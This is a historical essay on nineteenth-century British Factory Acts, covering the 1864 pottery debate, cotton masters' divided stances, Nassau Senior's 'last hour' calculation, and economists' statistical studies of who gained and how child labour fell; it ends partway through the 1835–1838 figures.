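By the time the Commons debated the bill, some of the manufacturers' representatives were attacking the report. They objected mainly to a letter in it from J. T. Arlidge, senior physician at the North Staffordshire Infirmary, who had described the potters as a degenerate population, two-thirds or more of them suffering from scrofula (a disease of the glands and bones). Henry Grenfell, one of the members who spoke for the trade, wrote to ask Arlidge what he had meant. Arlidge replied that he had been describing sick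 people, almost all of them seen at the infirmary, and that the true proportion was probably one-third. He stood by nearly everything else. Viscount Ingestre, who sat for North Staffordshire, added that a school inspector had withdrawn a statement about education in the district. Grenfell insisted that the manufacturers still accepted all the facts in their own memorial and disputed only those in the official report. William Copeland, himself a pottery manufacturer, complained that the report had stigmatised the trade.

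### The argument over half-time

The second reading, at which the Commons votes on a bill's general principle, took place on 14 June 1864. Nobody spoke against having a law for the potteries. Ingestre said that something must be done and that the question was how. He, Grenfell and Copeland all wanted to keep children out of the factories until they were ten, two years older than the bill required. But they objected to the half-time system. Grenfell asked why the government could not use the first three clauses of the Mines Regulation Act of 1860 instead, and Copeland had his own variant.

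| Proposal | Youngest age | Working day for children | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government's bill | 8 | 6½ hours until 13, after a transition | Part of each day |
| The Mines Act, favoured by Grenfell | 10 | Full time | A certificate that a boy of 10 or 11 could read and write |
| Copeland's variant | 10 | 7½ hours | As in the Mines Act, if it could be adapted |

The choice mattered to employers because it determined how long children aged ten to twelve could work each day. A potter would lose his youngest boys under the Mines Act model but could keep a ten-year-old at the jigger all day. Under the half-time system, he would need two boys for the same jigger, one for each half of the day. Opponents of the bill, both masters and workmen, said the district did not have enough children, since ironworks and collieries were already drawing boys away.

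Bruce answered that cotton and woollen towns also had ironworks and collieries nearby, and still found enough workers. He thought that the better-off potters kept their own children out of the factories because the work was unhealthy, and would send them if it became healthier. Adderley said that people had predicted the same shortage before every Factory Act and had always been wrong, and that a machine could turn a wheel if boys did run short.

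The government also had evidence about the Mines Act, most of it unfavourable. In Lancashire a school inspector found that almost anyone could pass as a "competent schoolmaster", and that "able to read and write" was interpreted just as loosely. His colleague in Northumberland reported that mine managers had stopped taking boys under twelve to avoid dealing with certificates. The boys found other work that the Act did not cover, and hardly any of them were in school. The inspector for Staffordshire called the education clauses a complete failure in that county. The pottery members were therefore asking for an arrangement that had already failed to get children taught in their own county, although the Act had done better at keeping boys under twelve out of the pits.

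Bruce conceded that eight was early to start work and that local feeling was strongly against it. He defended it on the grounds that parents tended not to send children to school until they began work, so starting work later would also mean starting school later. Adderley supported half-time for a different reason. He thought a boy could not begin too young if the work was light, but that a child of ten was not fit for a full day. He also did not believe in lessons after work, since an ironmaster near Birmingham had built evening schools for his boys and they slept on the benches.

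The Spectator of 18 June described Ingestre's position as a desire to defeat the most useful part of the measure. That may be unfair to him, since a minimum age of ten would have removed the youngest children altogether, and Once a Week had counted two thousand boys sent to work between the ages of six and ten. But under the plan that he and Grenfell supported, employers would have lost none of the hours worked by older children, who made up the rest of the child workforce.

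Bruce acknowledged that many of the workmen had petitioned against applying the Factory Act to the district, but said that these men employed the boys and generally treated them less humanely than the masters did. He was not neutral, but the men had a clear interest in opposing the bill. A potter paid his boy out of his own earnings, and under half-time he could no longer make up for a lost Monday by keeping the same boy until midnight on Friday.

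Adderley made the most general argument for the bill. He said a Factory Act was "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad", and that Parliament ought to spread it equally over every kind of employment. But he thought inspection was expensive and un-English, and hoped to rely on penalties with as little "espionage" as possible. With so few visits from inspectors, only very large fines would have protected the good manufacturer.

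Ingestre wanted to send the bill to a select committee, which could call witnesses. Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, warned that this would probably delay the law by a year. The House gave the bill its second reading without a division. Three days later, according to Hansard, it considered the bill in a committee of the whole House, and the half-time provision stayed in.

### What the Act imposed

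The Act of 1864 placed the potteries under the existing Factory Acts and widened the definition of a factory to include any place where people worked for hire in the listed trades. Owners had to limewash their workrooms every fourteen months or paint them in oil every seven years. Workers could no longer eat in rooms where certain processes went on, though the bill gave the potteries eighteen months to comply.

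The limits on hours also came in gradually. An owner could treat children of eleven as young persons, with a full day's work and no school, for the first six months, and children of twelve for the first thirty. The potteries therefore did not have to apply half-time to every child under thirteen until about the start of 1867.

The Act also let masters make special rules on cleanliness and ventilation, subject to the Home Secretary's approval, and set a penalty of up to £1 for workmen who broke them. Bruce said that the masters regarded this power as essential to their security. The commissioners had wanted the medical inspector, rather than the employer, to propose the special rules for the most dangerous processes.

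Employers in another trade objected to regulation and got looser rules. The bill as introduced also covered the finishing and packing of cloth, in which about 2,300 children and young persons worked. After protests from Bradford, Belfast, Dundee and Leeds, the government said it had investigated only Manchester and took the clause out. Some members were annoyed, and one blamed pressure from a group of German merchants in Bradford, though Grey denied communicating with anyone. According to *English Factory Legislation*, a second Act that July brought hand finishing under the looser law for bleach works. It let masters start the working day at six, seven or eight, and the factory inspectors complained that this undid the uniform day they depended on.

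The best-known evidence of how the pottery trade responded to its Act is a manufacturer's letter in the *Birmingham Daily Post* of March 1867, which Hutchins and Harrison quote. He wrote that nineteen-twentieths of the earthenware manufacturers, himself included, had opposed the Act when it was introduced, and that nineteen-twentieths would now be unwilling to part with it. Taken literally, this means only about nine of the 180 factories were in favour in 1864, far fewer than the 26 firms that had signed the memorial. He may have been exaggerating, but some of the signatories may well have opposed the Act, because they could want a ban on work before the age of ten without wanting the half-time rule. The letter is also one man's impression, written only weeks after the half-time rule was extended to twelve-year-olds, so the approval he described was mostly for the milder transitional version.

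### Why the manufacturers asked

The manufacturers' desire for help in controlling their workmen explains their complaints about the men's irregular weeks, the special rules they thought essential, and why so many workmen petitioned on the other side. Competition between firms does not explain these things. This desire is compatible with Marx's explanation, since a firm that could not discipline its potters for fear of losing them to a neighbour was also under pressure from competitors. But it makes the memorial weaker evidence than Marx suggests that the pressure came from competition on price.

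The large firms may also have expected the law to hurt their smaller competitors. Small manufacturers said they could not afford steam, so they would have suffered most if boys became scarce. But the large Staffordshire firms had not installed steam to turn their jiggers either. The factories best placed to profit from a shortage were those in Glasgow and Newcastle that had already replaced their boys. If the large Staffordshire firms had mainly wanted to burden small rivals, their spokesmen would have had little reason to resist half-time, which made boys even scarcer.

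The manufacturers may have been trying to head off a stricter law. Shaftesbury's motion had given them warning that an inquiry was likely, and their later preference for the Mines Act looks like an attempt to get the mildest law on offer. The memorial fits this motive less well, because a firm that only wanted to limit the damage would not usually tell the Home Secretary that its industry was deforming children's spines. The trade's representatives also did not try to stop the bill when they failed to change it, and Grenfell promised that the manufacturers would do their utmost to make either system work.

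That candour is also the best sign that the signatories meant what they wrote about the children. Bruce credited the masters with wanting to provide schools, and several factories had improved their ventilation or their stoves without any law requiring it. One master at Cobridge had introduced a stove that a boy did not have to enter. Bruce and Adderley both praised the signatories warmly, but neither claimed that any of them had already stopped taking children under ten.

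## How cotton employers divided over the Factory Acts

In 1864 nobody in the Commons opposed having a law for the potteries. In cotton, the first industry that Parliament regulated, most masters who took a public position had fought the tighter limits that reformers proposed. Some large employers did want a law, but they disagreed about what it should require, and only some of them were worried about competitors.

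No one counted how many masters took each side. Robert Owen's earlier meeting in Glasgow had rejected shorter hours outright. Kydd's *The History of the Factory Movement* records that during the Yorkshire controversy of the early 1830s, Bradford mill owners met to support regulation and opponents met at Halifax. Throndson's *A Question of Principle or Degree* cites a petition against the ten-hour bill of 1847 from 400 firms with 150,000 workers, though the House heard doubts about who some of the signatories were. The lace manufacturer John Heathcoat, member for Tiverton, voted for the bill, but it did not cover lace.

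### Employers who wanted a limit

The elder Sir Robert Peel's 1815 proposal became known as the first Ten Hours Bill. It set a minimum age of ten and a day of twelve and a half hours, including meals and schooling, which left ten hours for work. According to Hansard, when a speaker in 1846 objected that Peel had taken up the cause only after leaving the trade, the younger Peel, then Prime Minister, interrupted to say that his father had held the same views in 1802, while still a manufacturer.

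Peel's motive still doesn't fit Thackrah's account well. In 1802 he complained of mismanagement in his own mills, which he had no time to correct. He needed help controlling his managers, much as the Staffordshire firms later needed help controlling their potters.

Owen told Peel's committee that his shorter day had cost him very little, and that by the end of the year his yarn would be as cheap to make as before. He said his workers started promptly, watched the machines more closely and wanted to make up any loss. If he was right, other mill owners could have shortened the day without a law to protect them from their rivals. They may not have believed him, or they may have run their mills differently. Hutchins and Harrison conclude from the evidence of the time that some masters would gladly have worked shorter hours if not for competition from their neighbours. They add that these masters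 were less secure than someone like Richard Arkwright's son, who hired no children under ten.

By 1831 some of the larger cotton manufacturers were ready to adopt a twelve-hour day, partly because of public opinion. They seem to have been behind a clause in that year's Act that required the owner of a mill running at night to prove he had not employed anyone under the legal age. Hutchins and Harrison say that the large firms wanted to stop smaller neighbours from competing by working longer hours. The large firms may have wanted to avoid having to match those hours, or to burden weaker rivals, and the clause would have served either purpose.

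A group of master spinners in Manchester petitioned the following year for a law that would be "equal and effectual in its operation". They proposed limiting the hours a mill could run its engine, which would have stopped everyone's work at once. But most manufacturers who wanted a better law wanted to make the twelve-hour limit effective. The masters cared much more about everyone keeping the same hours than about the hours being short. The workers' leaders, by contrast, said they would take an ineffective ten-hour law over an effective one for eleven or twelve hours, because they thought Parliament would eventually have to enforce whatever limit it had set.

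John Fielden was the most important exception. His family firm at Todmorden employed between two and three thousand people, and he led the ten-hour campaign in the Commons in 1846 and 1847. He said that if the bill destroyed manufacturing, he would be voting for "the ruin of myself and family". Toms and Shepherd (2017), in *Accounting and social conflict*, argue that he wanted to compete on equal terms, with his competitors required to adopt the same hours.

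They also point to Fielden's local labour market. Power looms had put many of the district's hand weavers out of work, there had been riots in 1826, and Fielden was turning away scores of weavers every week. He expected shorter hours to create jobs for them. Robert Hyde Greg and the brothers Henry and Edmund Ashworth, who led the opposition, could not find enough workers and recruited poor families from the farming counties of the south. This is a plausible explanation of why rich men in the same trade disagreed, though it rests on only a few firms, whose owners also differed in politics.

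Fielden also argued, in a speech in 1841, that the trade already had more machinery than it could use at a profitable price, and that employers should respond to a glut by cutting output instead of producing more and lowering wages. A legal limit on working hours would have made them all cut output together. It might have raised prices for customers as well as giving workers more rest.

Toms and Shepherd say that the Fielden mills had a long tradition of working ten hours. But in the summer of 1847, according to a newspaper report that Throndson quotes, the Fieldens won praise for working eleven hours and paying their day hands for twelve. The tradition had presumably lapsed by then, in which case even the best-known supporter of a ten-hour law did not keep to ten hours until the law required it.

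### Masters who obeyed and complained about those who did not

The Act of 1833 created another group of supporters, employers who obeyed it and were losing business to those who did not. Leonard Horner, one of the factory inspectors, told a Commons committee in 1840 that probably nine mills in ten kept to twelve hours for young persons. Competition helped enforce this limit because neighbours could see from a mill's lighted windows that it was working late, though they could not see how long a nine-year-old had been inside.

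A minority of owners were already using relays to get round the limit on working hours. The law-abiding manufacturers petitioned Parliament for protection from what Hutchins and Harrison call "the immoral competition of their fellows".

Other owners sent home everybody under eighteen after twelve hours and kept their mills running with women, whose hours the Act did not limit. Sir James Graham, the Home Secretary, told the Commons in 1844 that these owners were evading the law, although the law allowed the practice. Many masters evidently felt the same way, and Hutchins and Harrison count their resentment among the reasons Parliament brought women under the twelve-hour limit that year.

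Employers made the same complaint again after the Ten Hours Act. Lancashire masters who kept to the new limit accused Horner of tolerating relays and said they could not compete with mills that used them. Employers were still complaining of their competitors' infringements in March 1850, when thirty Bradford clergymen sent a memorial about the defects of the Act. Lord Ashley told the Commons that only a small minority of manufacturers used relays.

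These complaints are the best evidence from cotton for the claim that long hours spread by competition. The masters who complained were already paying for shorter hours and could see which competitors were not. But they were asking Parliament to enforce or tighten a law that already bound them. Some may well have opposed that law in 1833, and would have welcomed its repeal for everyone.

### The attempt to lower the protected age in 1836

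The 1833 Act phased in its limit on children's hours, which first covered twelve-year-olds on 1 March 1836. Within days, the government announced a bill to remove them from it. Hansard's *Factories Regulations Bill* reports the debate of 9 May, in which Charles Poulett Thomson, President of the Board of Trade, proposed that twelve-year-olds again be allowed to work twelve hours a day.

Thomson presented this as a kindness to the children. Masters were threatening to dismiss everyone under thirteen because they could not find enough children to work in shifts in Manchester, Glasgow and other large towns. The Act's opponents said 35,000 children would lose their jobs, while ministers put the number at 25,000 to 27,000. Thomson had also consulted 48 doctors, and 43 told him that the longer week would not harm children who were properly fed and clothed.

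Ashley replied that the mills could not run without these children, so the masters could not carry out their threat. He quoted the inspector Rickards, who had reported that owners were building new mills and that demand for children would grow with them. He also quoted Horner's view that a child who started at thirteen or fourteen would never become an expert worker. Ashley took his medical evidence from the royal commission of 1833, where by his count 16 of the 31 medical men had favoured a ten-hour limit.

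Manchester workers sent a petition with 33,000 signatures against the bill. The government won by only two votes and dropped the bill, so twelve-year-olds kept their protection.

Thomson had a stronger argument against going further, to a ten-hour day. Britain sold between two-thirds and three-quarters of its manufactures abroad, he said, and factories were springing up in Saxony, Switzerland and the United States. He compared the loss of two hours' work to a tax of twopence on every pound of raw cotton. A British law could stop Manchester mills from undercutting each other by working longer, but it could not stop a mill in Saxony from undercutting them all. An exporter could therefore want limits on his British competitors' hours and still fear a law that left foreign mills free.

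This was less serious if British mills had much lower costs than foreign ones. John Welsford Cowell, who chaired one of the 1833 commission's district committees, had compared British and foreign costs and found that British mills could produce more cheaply, which suggests that they had some room for shorter hours. The commission took no account of his findings in its recommendations. Ashley pointed out that Thomson had faced the same warnings about foreign competition in 1833 and had rejected them.

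### Nassau Senior's last hour

In 1837 the Oxford economist Nassau Senior produced a calculation for opponents of a ten-hour day. He imagined a mill owner with £100,000, of which £80,000 was in buildings and machinery and £20,000 in raw material and wages. The mill ran for an average of eleven and a half hours a day, or 23 half-hours, and produced goods worth £115,000 a year. Each half-hour therefore accounted for £5,000 of the year's output.

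| Part of the day | Goods produced in a year | What they paid for |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 half-hours | £100,000 | Replacing the capital |
| Next half-hour | £5,000 | Wear of the mill and machinery |
| Last 2 half-hours | £10,000 | Net profit |

Senior concluded that a mill made all of its net profit in the last hour of the working day. By his reasoning, if Parliament shortened the day by an hour, the owner would make no net profit, and if it cut another half hour, he could not even cover the wear on his machines.

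Senior wrongly assumed that a mill making less cloth would still spend as much on raw material and wages. By his own figures, the £20,000 spent on these came back to the owner in somewhat more than two months, or about five times a year. That makes £100,000 a year, the amount he deducted for replacing the capital. Most of that money bought cotton, and a mill that spins for one hour less uses less cotton.

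The next table shows how losing an hour affects the same mill. The last column assumes that material and wages fall in proportion to output, as they would if the owner paid his workers by the piece. Figures are rounded to the nearest £100.

| | 11½ hours | 10½ hours, as Senior had it | 10½ hours, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | £115,000 | £105,000 | £105,000 |
| Material and wages | £100,000 | £100,000 | £91,300 |
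| Wear | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Net profit | £10,000 | £0 | £8,700 |

Profit falls by 13 per cent instead of disappearing. The fall would be larger if the workers kept their full pay. If £30,000 of the £100,000 went on wages and the owner kept paying all of it, his profit would be about £6,100.

Senior adjusted costs for a longer working day but not for a shorter one. He thought another hour and a half would require about £2,600 more circulating capital, an increase on £20,000 in proportion to the added time.

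He also assumed that prices would stay the same and that workers would produce as much in their twelfth hour as in their second. Hutchins and Harrison regret that he did not know Owen's evidence on this. They mention cases, apparently from a government inquiry of the early 1840s, in which employers lost money by lengthening the working day.

Thomas Milner Gibson used Senior's argument against Ashley in the Commons in 1844, and the newspapers attacked it within days. One objection was that only a mill owner or Mr Senior would expect to get his whole capital back in a year. This was a fair reading of Senior's words, though probably not what he meant. The Spectator noticed the problem with raw material, and added that if prices did rise, customers would be paying a reasonable sum to give cotton workers two hours' leisure a day.

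### What the mill owners' accounts contained

Some mill costs, such as rent, salaries and interest on buildings, did not fall with output, and both sides had reason to misstate them. Toms and Shepherd compared what the employers told Parliament with their surviving account books.

Greg gave the royal commission of 1833 figures from one of his family's mills, Quarry Bank in Cheshire, for a single year of poor trade. One of the commissioners also published the accounts of an unnamed mill to show how small profits were, and its figures for 1829 to 1831 exactly match Quarry Bank's private ledger. The family's mill at Bury was far more profitable. Quarry Bank's expenses included rent and interest that the partners charged to the mill and credited to themselves. Greg also told the commission how much he wrote off each year for the ageing of his buildings and machinery, but the surviving books show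 no such deductions. The workers' committees had boycotted the commission because they expected it to side with the owners, so they were not there to challenge his figures.

In the 1840s the Ashworths calculated that their fixed costs were 3.9d. per pound of yarn. Toms and Shepherd sorted the items in the Ashworths' own ledger and got about 1.9d. The reformers' figures were too low. Those given by Ashley and William Kenworthy, a Blackburn manufacturer who wanted shorter hours, imply only about 0.3d., because the two men assumed that nearly every cost would fall with output. Horner's estimates for two comparable mills were 0.8d. and 1.3d.

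Toms and Shepherd calculate from the Ashworth ledger that cutting the working week from 69 hours to 60 would have reduced the firm's profit by a quarter, assuming that prices and hourly output did not change. Greg and the Ashworths therefore had a real grievance, even though they exaggerated it, and a firm that expected to lose so much did not need bad motives to oppose the law.

### What happened after 1847

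The Ten Hours Act took effect during a slump, which makes its first effects hard to judge. In March 1847 only 92 of Manchester's 179 mills were working full time. Employers in several towns cut wages by a tenth that autumn. Hutchins and Harrison attribute the cuts to the slump rather than the Act, because workers at Ashton who struck against the cut went back to working only seven hours a day.

Some manufacturers tried to stop the final step from eleven hours to ten. Workers petitioned for repeal but later said they had signed for fear of dismissal. Horner then had more than ten thousand men questioned, and 70 per cent of them preferred ten hours even if it meant lower wages.

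Henry Ward, the MP for Sheffield, had made a better forecast than Senior. In 1846 he warned that men would keep working twelve hours, helped by two sets of women and young people. Many mills did something like this when trade recovered, until the Act of 1850 fixed the hours between which women and young people could work.

That Act set a 60-hour week, where Senior had assumed 69. He had said that a cut of this size, an hour and a half a day, would destroy even gross profit. Yet the cotton industry continued to expand. Toms and Shepherd report that the return on capital in samples of cotton firms averaged 6.6 per cent from 1836 to 1847 and 11.8 per cent from 1849 to 1860.

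These figures do not prove that shorter hours raised profits. The earlier years included two severe depressions, and the firms might have earned even more in the 1850s with a longer day. But by Senior's arithmetic, a mill on a 60-hour week could not make a profit unless prices rose or workers produced more per hour, and he had allowed for neither. The older warnings that factory laws would drive the trade abroad had not come true either. In 1846, one speaker told the Commons that manufacturers were using five times as much raw cotton as in 1819.

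### Opponents who changed their minds

The radical politician John Arthur Roebuck had been one of the fiercest opponents of limits on adult labour, but in 1860 he withdrew his opposition and joined Ashley, by then Lord Shaftesbury, in promoting a bill for bleaching and dyeing works. He already knew how bad the mills could be. In 1838 he had visited a cotton mill in Glasgow and written to his wife that the sight froze his blood and that he nearly fainted. Six years later he still told the Commons that the accounts of misery in the factories were exaggerated. By 1860 he had seen the law in operation for more than a decade, which may have done more to persuade him than any description of the work.

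Many masters seem to have changed their minds sooner. In 1850 Ashley said that a large body of them had accepted the Ten Hours Act, helped it work well and declared their approval of the results. He was trying to win votes for an amendment and restore good feeling between masters and workers, so he had reason to present the masters favourably. Parliament was still receiving petitions that year for a return to eleven hours.

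An employer who says he was wrong to oppose a law is more believable than one who says he was right all along. But his firm survived, and any owner the law had put out of business would not have been there to testify. The surviving employer has also already paid for the change, and repeal would let newcomers undercut him, so he has a reason to defend the law even if he still thinks it is a bad one. Approval in the 1850s or 1860s is therefore good evidence that the limits were bearable, but much weaker evidence that employers had secretly wanted them.

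Employers who accepted shorter hours did not necessarily accept regulation in general. In the 1850s mill owners formed a national association to fight the rules on fencing dangerous machinery.

### Small employers and the workers at Blackburn

Marx describes an episode in Blackburn in 1871 in which the larger firms took advantage of a voluntary cut in hours, and the small employers then encouraged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour law. Forty years earlier, large firms had wanted the law to restrain small ones. A firm's size is therefore a poor guide to which side it will take. In both cases, the employers who wanted a legal limit were those who stood to lose from their competitors' conduct.

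A legal limit on everybody's hours would not necessarily have removed the advantage of firms that both spun and wove, so the small employers may have hoped for too much from the law.

The story is about one town, and Marx told it because it suited his view of competition. Even so, it suggests that workers' campaigns and employers' wishes are not always rival explanations.

### Workers, landowners and the Ten Hours movement

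Another possible explanation is that workers and their allies forced the laws through, and employers adapted afterwards. The Ten Hours movement took hold in 1830, when Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire Tory, began publishing letters that compared the treatment of mill children to slavery. He had learned about the children from John Wood, a manufacturer who had been quietly trying to improve conditions. Workers formed Short Time Committees across Yorkshire and Lancashire. In April 1832 more than 12,000 people gathered at York, many after walking through the night in heavy rain. A meeting near Bradford in July 1833 drew at least 100,000.

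The workers wanted shorter hours for themselves as well as for the children. Most politicians would not limit a grown man's hours, but limiting the hours of his young helpers would shorten his day too. From 1841 the committees used the same argument about women. Opponents accused them, with some justification, of hiding their real aim of shortening men's hours.

Supporters of a ten-hour day also had allies among landowners, who had different motives. In the 1840s manufacturers were campaigning against the Corn Laws, which protected British landowners from imported grain. Landowners who resented the campaign could respond with stories about the factories, and Hutchins and Harrison think many of them voted for ten hours partly to obstruct the manufacturers. The parties were badly split. In March 1844 the Commons voted in effect for a ten-hour day, but within a fortnight it had rejected both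 ten hours and twelve. The Tory government opposed ten hours, while the Whig leader Lord John Russell supported it.

Toms and Shepherd give the reforming employers a larger part in the victory of 1847. In their view, Fielden and Kenworthy ended their opponents' monopoly on figures from inside the mills, and the ten-hour day would have come later without them. Fielden could use Kenworthy's figures to tell the Commons that the change would add only a farthing to the cost of a yard of cloth. This must have helped, but The Times thought few people had changed their minds since 1844. It pointed instead to the slump, because nobody could claim that the country needed a twelve-hour day when the mills could not find enough business for ten hours.

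The relative influence of employers and workers differed from one Act to the next. Peel and Owen started the legislation of 1802 and 1819, before the Ten Hours movement existed. In 1833 public agitation made some law unavoidable, but manufacturers suggested inspectors to the royal commission, an idea the workers' leaders ridiculed. In 1847 a few employers helped pass a limit on working hours that most of the others had resisted. Employers therefore influenced how the law bound their competitors more than how short it made the working day.

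Even employers who moved towards shorter hours often did so under pressure. At a meeting in the autumn of 1837, mill owners in Yorkshire tried to persuade workers to settle for an eleven-hour law. The Short Time Committees had only four days' notice, but they brought enough delegates to defeat the proposal by about six to one.

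## What the statistics show about who gained and whether child labour fell

Petitions and speeches record what mill owners wanted Parliament to believe. Since the 1970s, some economists have instead tried to infer who wanted the 1833 Act from who gained by it. Other researchers have examined whether the Act reduced child labour at all. If mills were already employing fewer children, an owner who accepted a limit gave up little.

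### Steam mills and water mills

The best-known attempt to identify the winners is the economist Howard Marvel's. His *Factory Regulation* (1977) argued that the leading textile manufacturers intended the 1833 Act to restrict output. Cloth prices would then rise, and owners whom the limits barely affected would earn more from their existing mills. This strategy is known as raising rivals' costs. Marvel thought that large steam-powered mills gained and that smaller water-powered mills, which relied more on children, lost.

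A water mill had to stop when its river ran low or flooded, and the owner then wanted everyone, children included, to work longer on other days to catch up. A legal limit on hours made the lost time harder to recover. Steam mills rarely had this problem. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, reports that such stoppages left men alternating between idleness and overwork, and that children were treated worst where they had to keep pace with these men.

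Marvel also argued that the Factory Act passed because the Reform Act of 1832 had given the textile industry more power in Parliament. According to Jane Takes on History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020), this helps explain why the same Parliament passed a harsh Poor Law a year after it protected factory children. The Poor Law tried to make paupers enter a workhouse before they could get any relief, so compassion would not easily explain both laws.

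To test his theory, Marvel looked at which mills the authorities penalised under the Act, and found that small mills received a disproportionate share of the penalties. He was not sure why. The large mills may have had political influence, or the small ones may have broken the law more often. *The Industrial Revolution* calls the small mills and the water mills the worst in every respect. If so, an impartial inspector would also have prosecuted them more. Marvel's result is therefore good evidence of who bore the burden of the Act, but not of whether anyone intended that outcome.

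His theory also holds only if water mills depended more on children than steam mills did. Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, found no reliable national figures, but 1835 returns from particular districts and factories implied that the proportion of children was 50 to 200 per cent higher in water mills than in steam mills. Using the low end of that range, he estimated that children made up 14 per cent of workers in steam mills and 21 per cent in water mills.

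The difference may have had little to do with water. Galbi (1997), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills*, analysed an 1838 survey of 63 English towns, with 1,353 cotton factories and 187,537 workers. Holding constant the total horsepower of each town's cotton mills, the number of people available for work and the other factory jobs on offer, he found that the source of power made little difference to the mix of children, women and men. If anything, towns that had only water power employed fewer children relative to men.

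This is a serious objection to Marvel, but it doesn't disprove his theory. By 1838 the inspectors had been enforcing the limits on children's hours for two or three years. If the Act had forced water mills to dismiss children, as Marvel's theory suggests, the difference might already have disappeared. Galbi also counted everyone under sixteen as a child, while the strictest limits applied only to those under thirteen.

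Toms and Shepherd criticise the division into steam and water mills on different grounds. The owners who campaigned against a ten-hour day in 1833 included Robert Hyde Greg, whose Quarry Bank mill ran on water, and Holland Hoole, who had a steam mill in Manchester. Hoole's opposition is compatible with Marvel's theory, because a steam owner could oppose ten hours for everyone under eighteen and still welcome the milder Act that passed. Greg is harder to explain. By Marvel's account the Act should have hurt him, but the royal commission relied on his figures, and Toms and Shepherd regard the outcome as largely a success for his side. He later led the opposition to the inspectors, which fits Marvel's theory better.

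Marvel's claim that the law favoured large firms has more support. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) examines Quarry Bank and the Strutt family's mills at Belper in Derbyshire, two of the largest cotton businesses in the country. It suggests that large firms could better afford to meet the law's requirements for employing children, such as setting up a school, paying fees and organising the children into shifts. But both businesses had grown using water power and employed a higher proportion of children than the official average. On this evidence, large firms had an advantage because they could afford to keep employing children legally, whereas Marvel thought it was because they needed children less.

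### Did the spinners gain?

Other economists think the winners were adult workers. Anderson and Tollison made this argument in 1984, and Anderson and other co-authors developed it in 1989. Özgür (2012), in *Senior vs. Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act*, traces it to an 1837 letter by Nassau Senior. Senior said the operatives' real aim was to raise the price of their own labour. The spinners were only about a twentieth of the workforce but were well organised, and they had failed to win a ten-hour day through their union. So, in Senior's account, they spread false stories of cruelty to children, hoping that a ten-hour limit for everyone under eighteen would shorten their own day.

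The journalist William Cooke Taylor explained in 1844 how the workers expected to profit. Employers who lost the labour of children and women would need more men. Cutting the working day from twelve hours to ten would also require about a fifth more factories to produce the same amount of cloth, and the new factories would need workers.

Spinners had reasons to worry about competition from children. In 1829 the secretary of the Manchester spinners' union, John Doherty, proposed that spinners should teach the trade only to their own sons and brothers. Galbi looked for this behaviour in mill rosters from 1818 and 1819, using surnames to identify relatives. Among boys who worked for a male spinner with the same surname, 41 per cent were fourteen or older, compared with 24 per cent of the other boys. This suggests that spinners kept their relatives on and let other boys go before they could become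 rivals, although only 73 boys in the sample shared the spinner's surname.

But the 1833 Act probably made the spinners worse off, and it was not the law they had asked for. Parliament cut the hours of children under thirteen and left young persons at twelve hours, so a mill could keep its men working by replacing one set of children with another during the day. Senior wrote in the same letter that parents had lost their children's wages, and that spinners had to hire older assistants who cost more. Cooke Taylor added that the mills would replace the children with untrained labourers from Wales, Scotland and Ireland, who would soon compete with the men. The spinners' self-interest does not explain why Parliament passed this Act, though it may explain why the spinners campaigned.

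Özgür compared four books about the factories, published between 1835 and 1845. Cooke Taylor and Andrew Ure blamed self-interested unions, while Peter Gaskell and Friedrich Engels pointed to the conditions in the mills. Ure admired the factory system so much that he described the children at work as "lively elves", so his opinion of the union's motives is not worth much. Senior was also arguing against the union's main demand. Özgür contrasts him with the twentieth-century economic historian Karl Polanyi, who thought workers had hardly any influence on the Act and credited landowners in conflict with the manufacturers.

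Marvel's theory and the spinner theory both rest on inferring a purpose from a benefit that somebody gained or expected. The inference is weak because people miscalculate, as the spinners seem to have done, and because several groups can gain from the same law. Some people who shaped the Act also had no mills or wages at stake. Edwin Chadwick, who drafted the bill, followed the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and believed in central administration. The Peel Web notes that manufacturers suggested the inspectors, but that Chadwick and his colleague Southwood Smith would have included them anyway.

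Statistics are more useful for ruling out a motive than for proving one. If steam mills had lost money because of the Act, we would doubt that their owners designed it. To show that they did, we would need letters they wrote before it passed, or a record of how members of Parliament who owned mills voted on its clauses.

### The falling share of children before 1833

Cotton mills relied less on children in 1833 than they had a generation earlier. In a 1788 survey of 143 water mills, which Galbi cites, children made up two-thirds of the workers on powered machinery. In 1835, before the new Act had taken full effect, 43 per cent of the workers in 982 mills were under eighteen. These two surveys are hard to compare because they covered different kinds of mills and may have defined children differently. Galbi also gives figures for three towns, with the same age limit throughout.

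| Town | Share of cotton workers under 18, 1816–19 | Share in 1835 |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 47% | 39% |
| Stockport | 58% | 36% |
| Preston | 65% | 47% |

Galbi's explanation is that the child workers grew up to become experienced adult workers. The first mills had trained children because they could not find adults who were used to regular hours and close supervision. In a sample of workers at Manchester and Stockport mills from 1818 and 1819, half had started before they were ten, and only 8 per cent had started at twenty-one or later.

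Several kinds of evidence support Galbi. In 1833 the royal commission asked mill managers to compare workers who had started in infancy with those who had started later. Of the managers who gave an opinion, 84 per cent preferred those who had started young. Galbi also used labour contracts that set children's wages in advance for families who moved north from the farming counties in the 1830s. Two years in a mill raised a boy's pay by about 18 per cent and a girl's by 26 per cent, on top of any increase for age.

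If he is right, towns with more cotton mills should have had more trained adults and relied less on children. He found this pattern in the 63 towns. By his estimates, doubling a town's cotton horsepower would have reduced the number of children per man by about 14 per cent. However, this effect accounts for only 40 per cent of the fall in Manchester between 1818–19 and 1838, and half of the fall in Stockport, so something else was also reducing the mills' reliance on children.

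Employment in Manchester's cotton factories grew by 4.9 per cent a year between 1815 and 1841. At that rate, the number of workers under eighteen would have nearly doubled between 1818 and 1835, even though their share of the workforce fell from 47 to 39 per cent. Parliament could have seen more children working every year while the average mill owner depended on them less.

### The fall between 1835 and 1838

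Nardinelli used the factory inspectors' returns from 1835 onwards, together with earlier parliamentary inquiries, to follow the employment of children under thirteen in textile factories. The inspectors did not start enforcing the Act until after their 1835 count, so he could treat that year as the last before regulation. Between 1835 and 1838 the number of children fell from 56,000 to 33,000, and their share of the workforce fell from 15.9 to 7.9 per cent.

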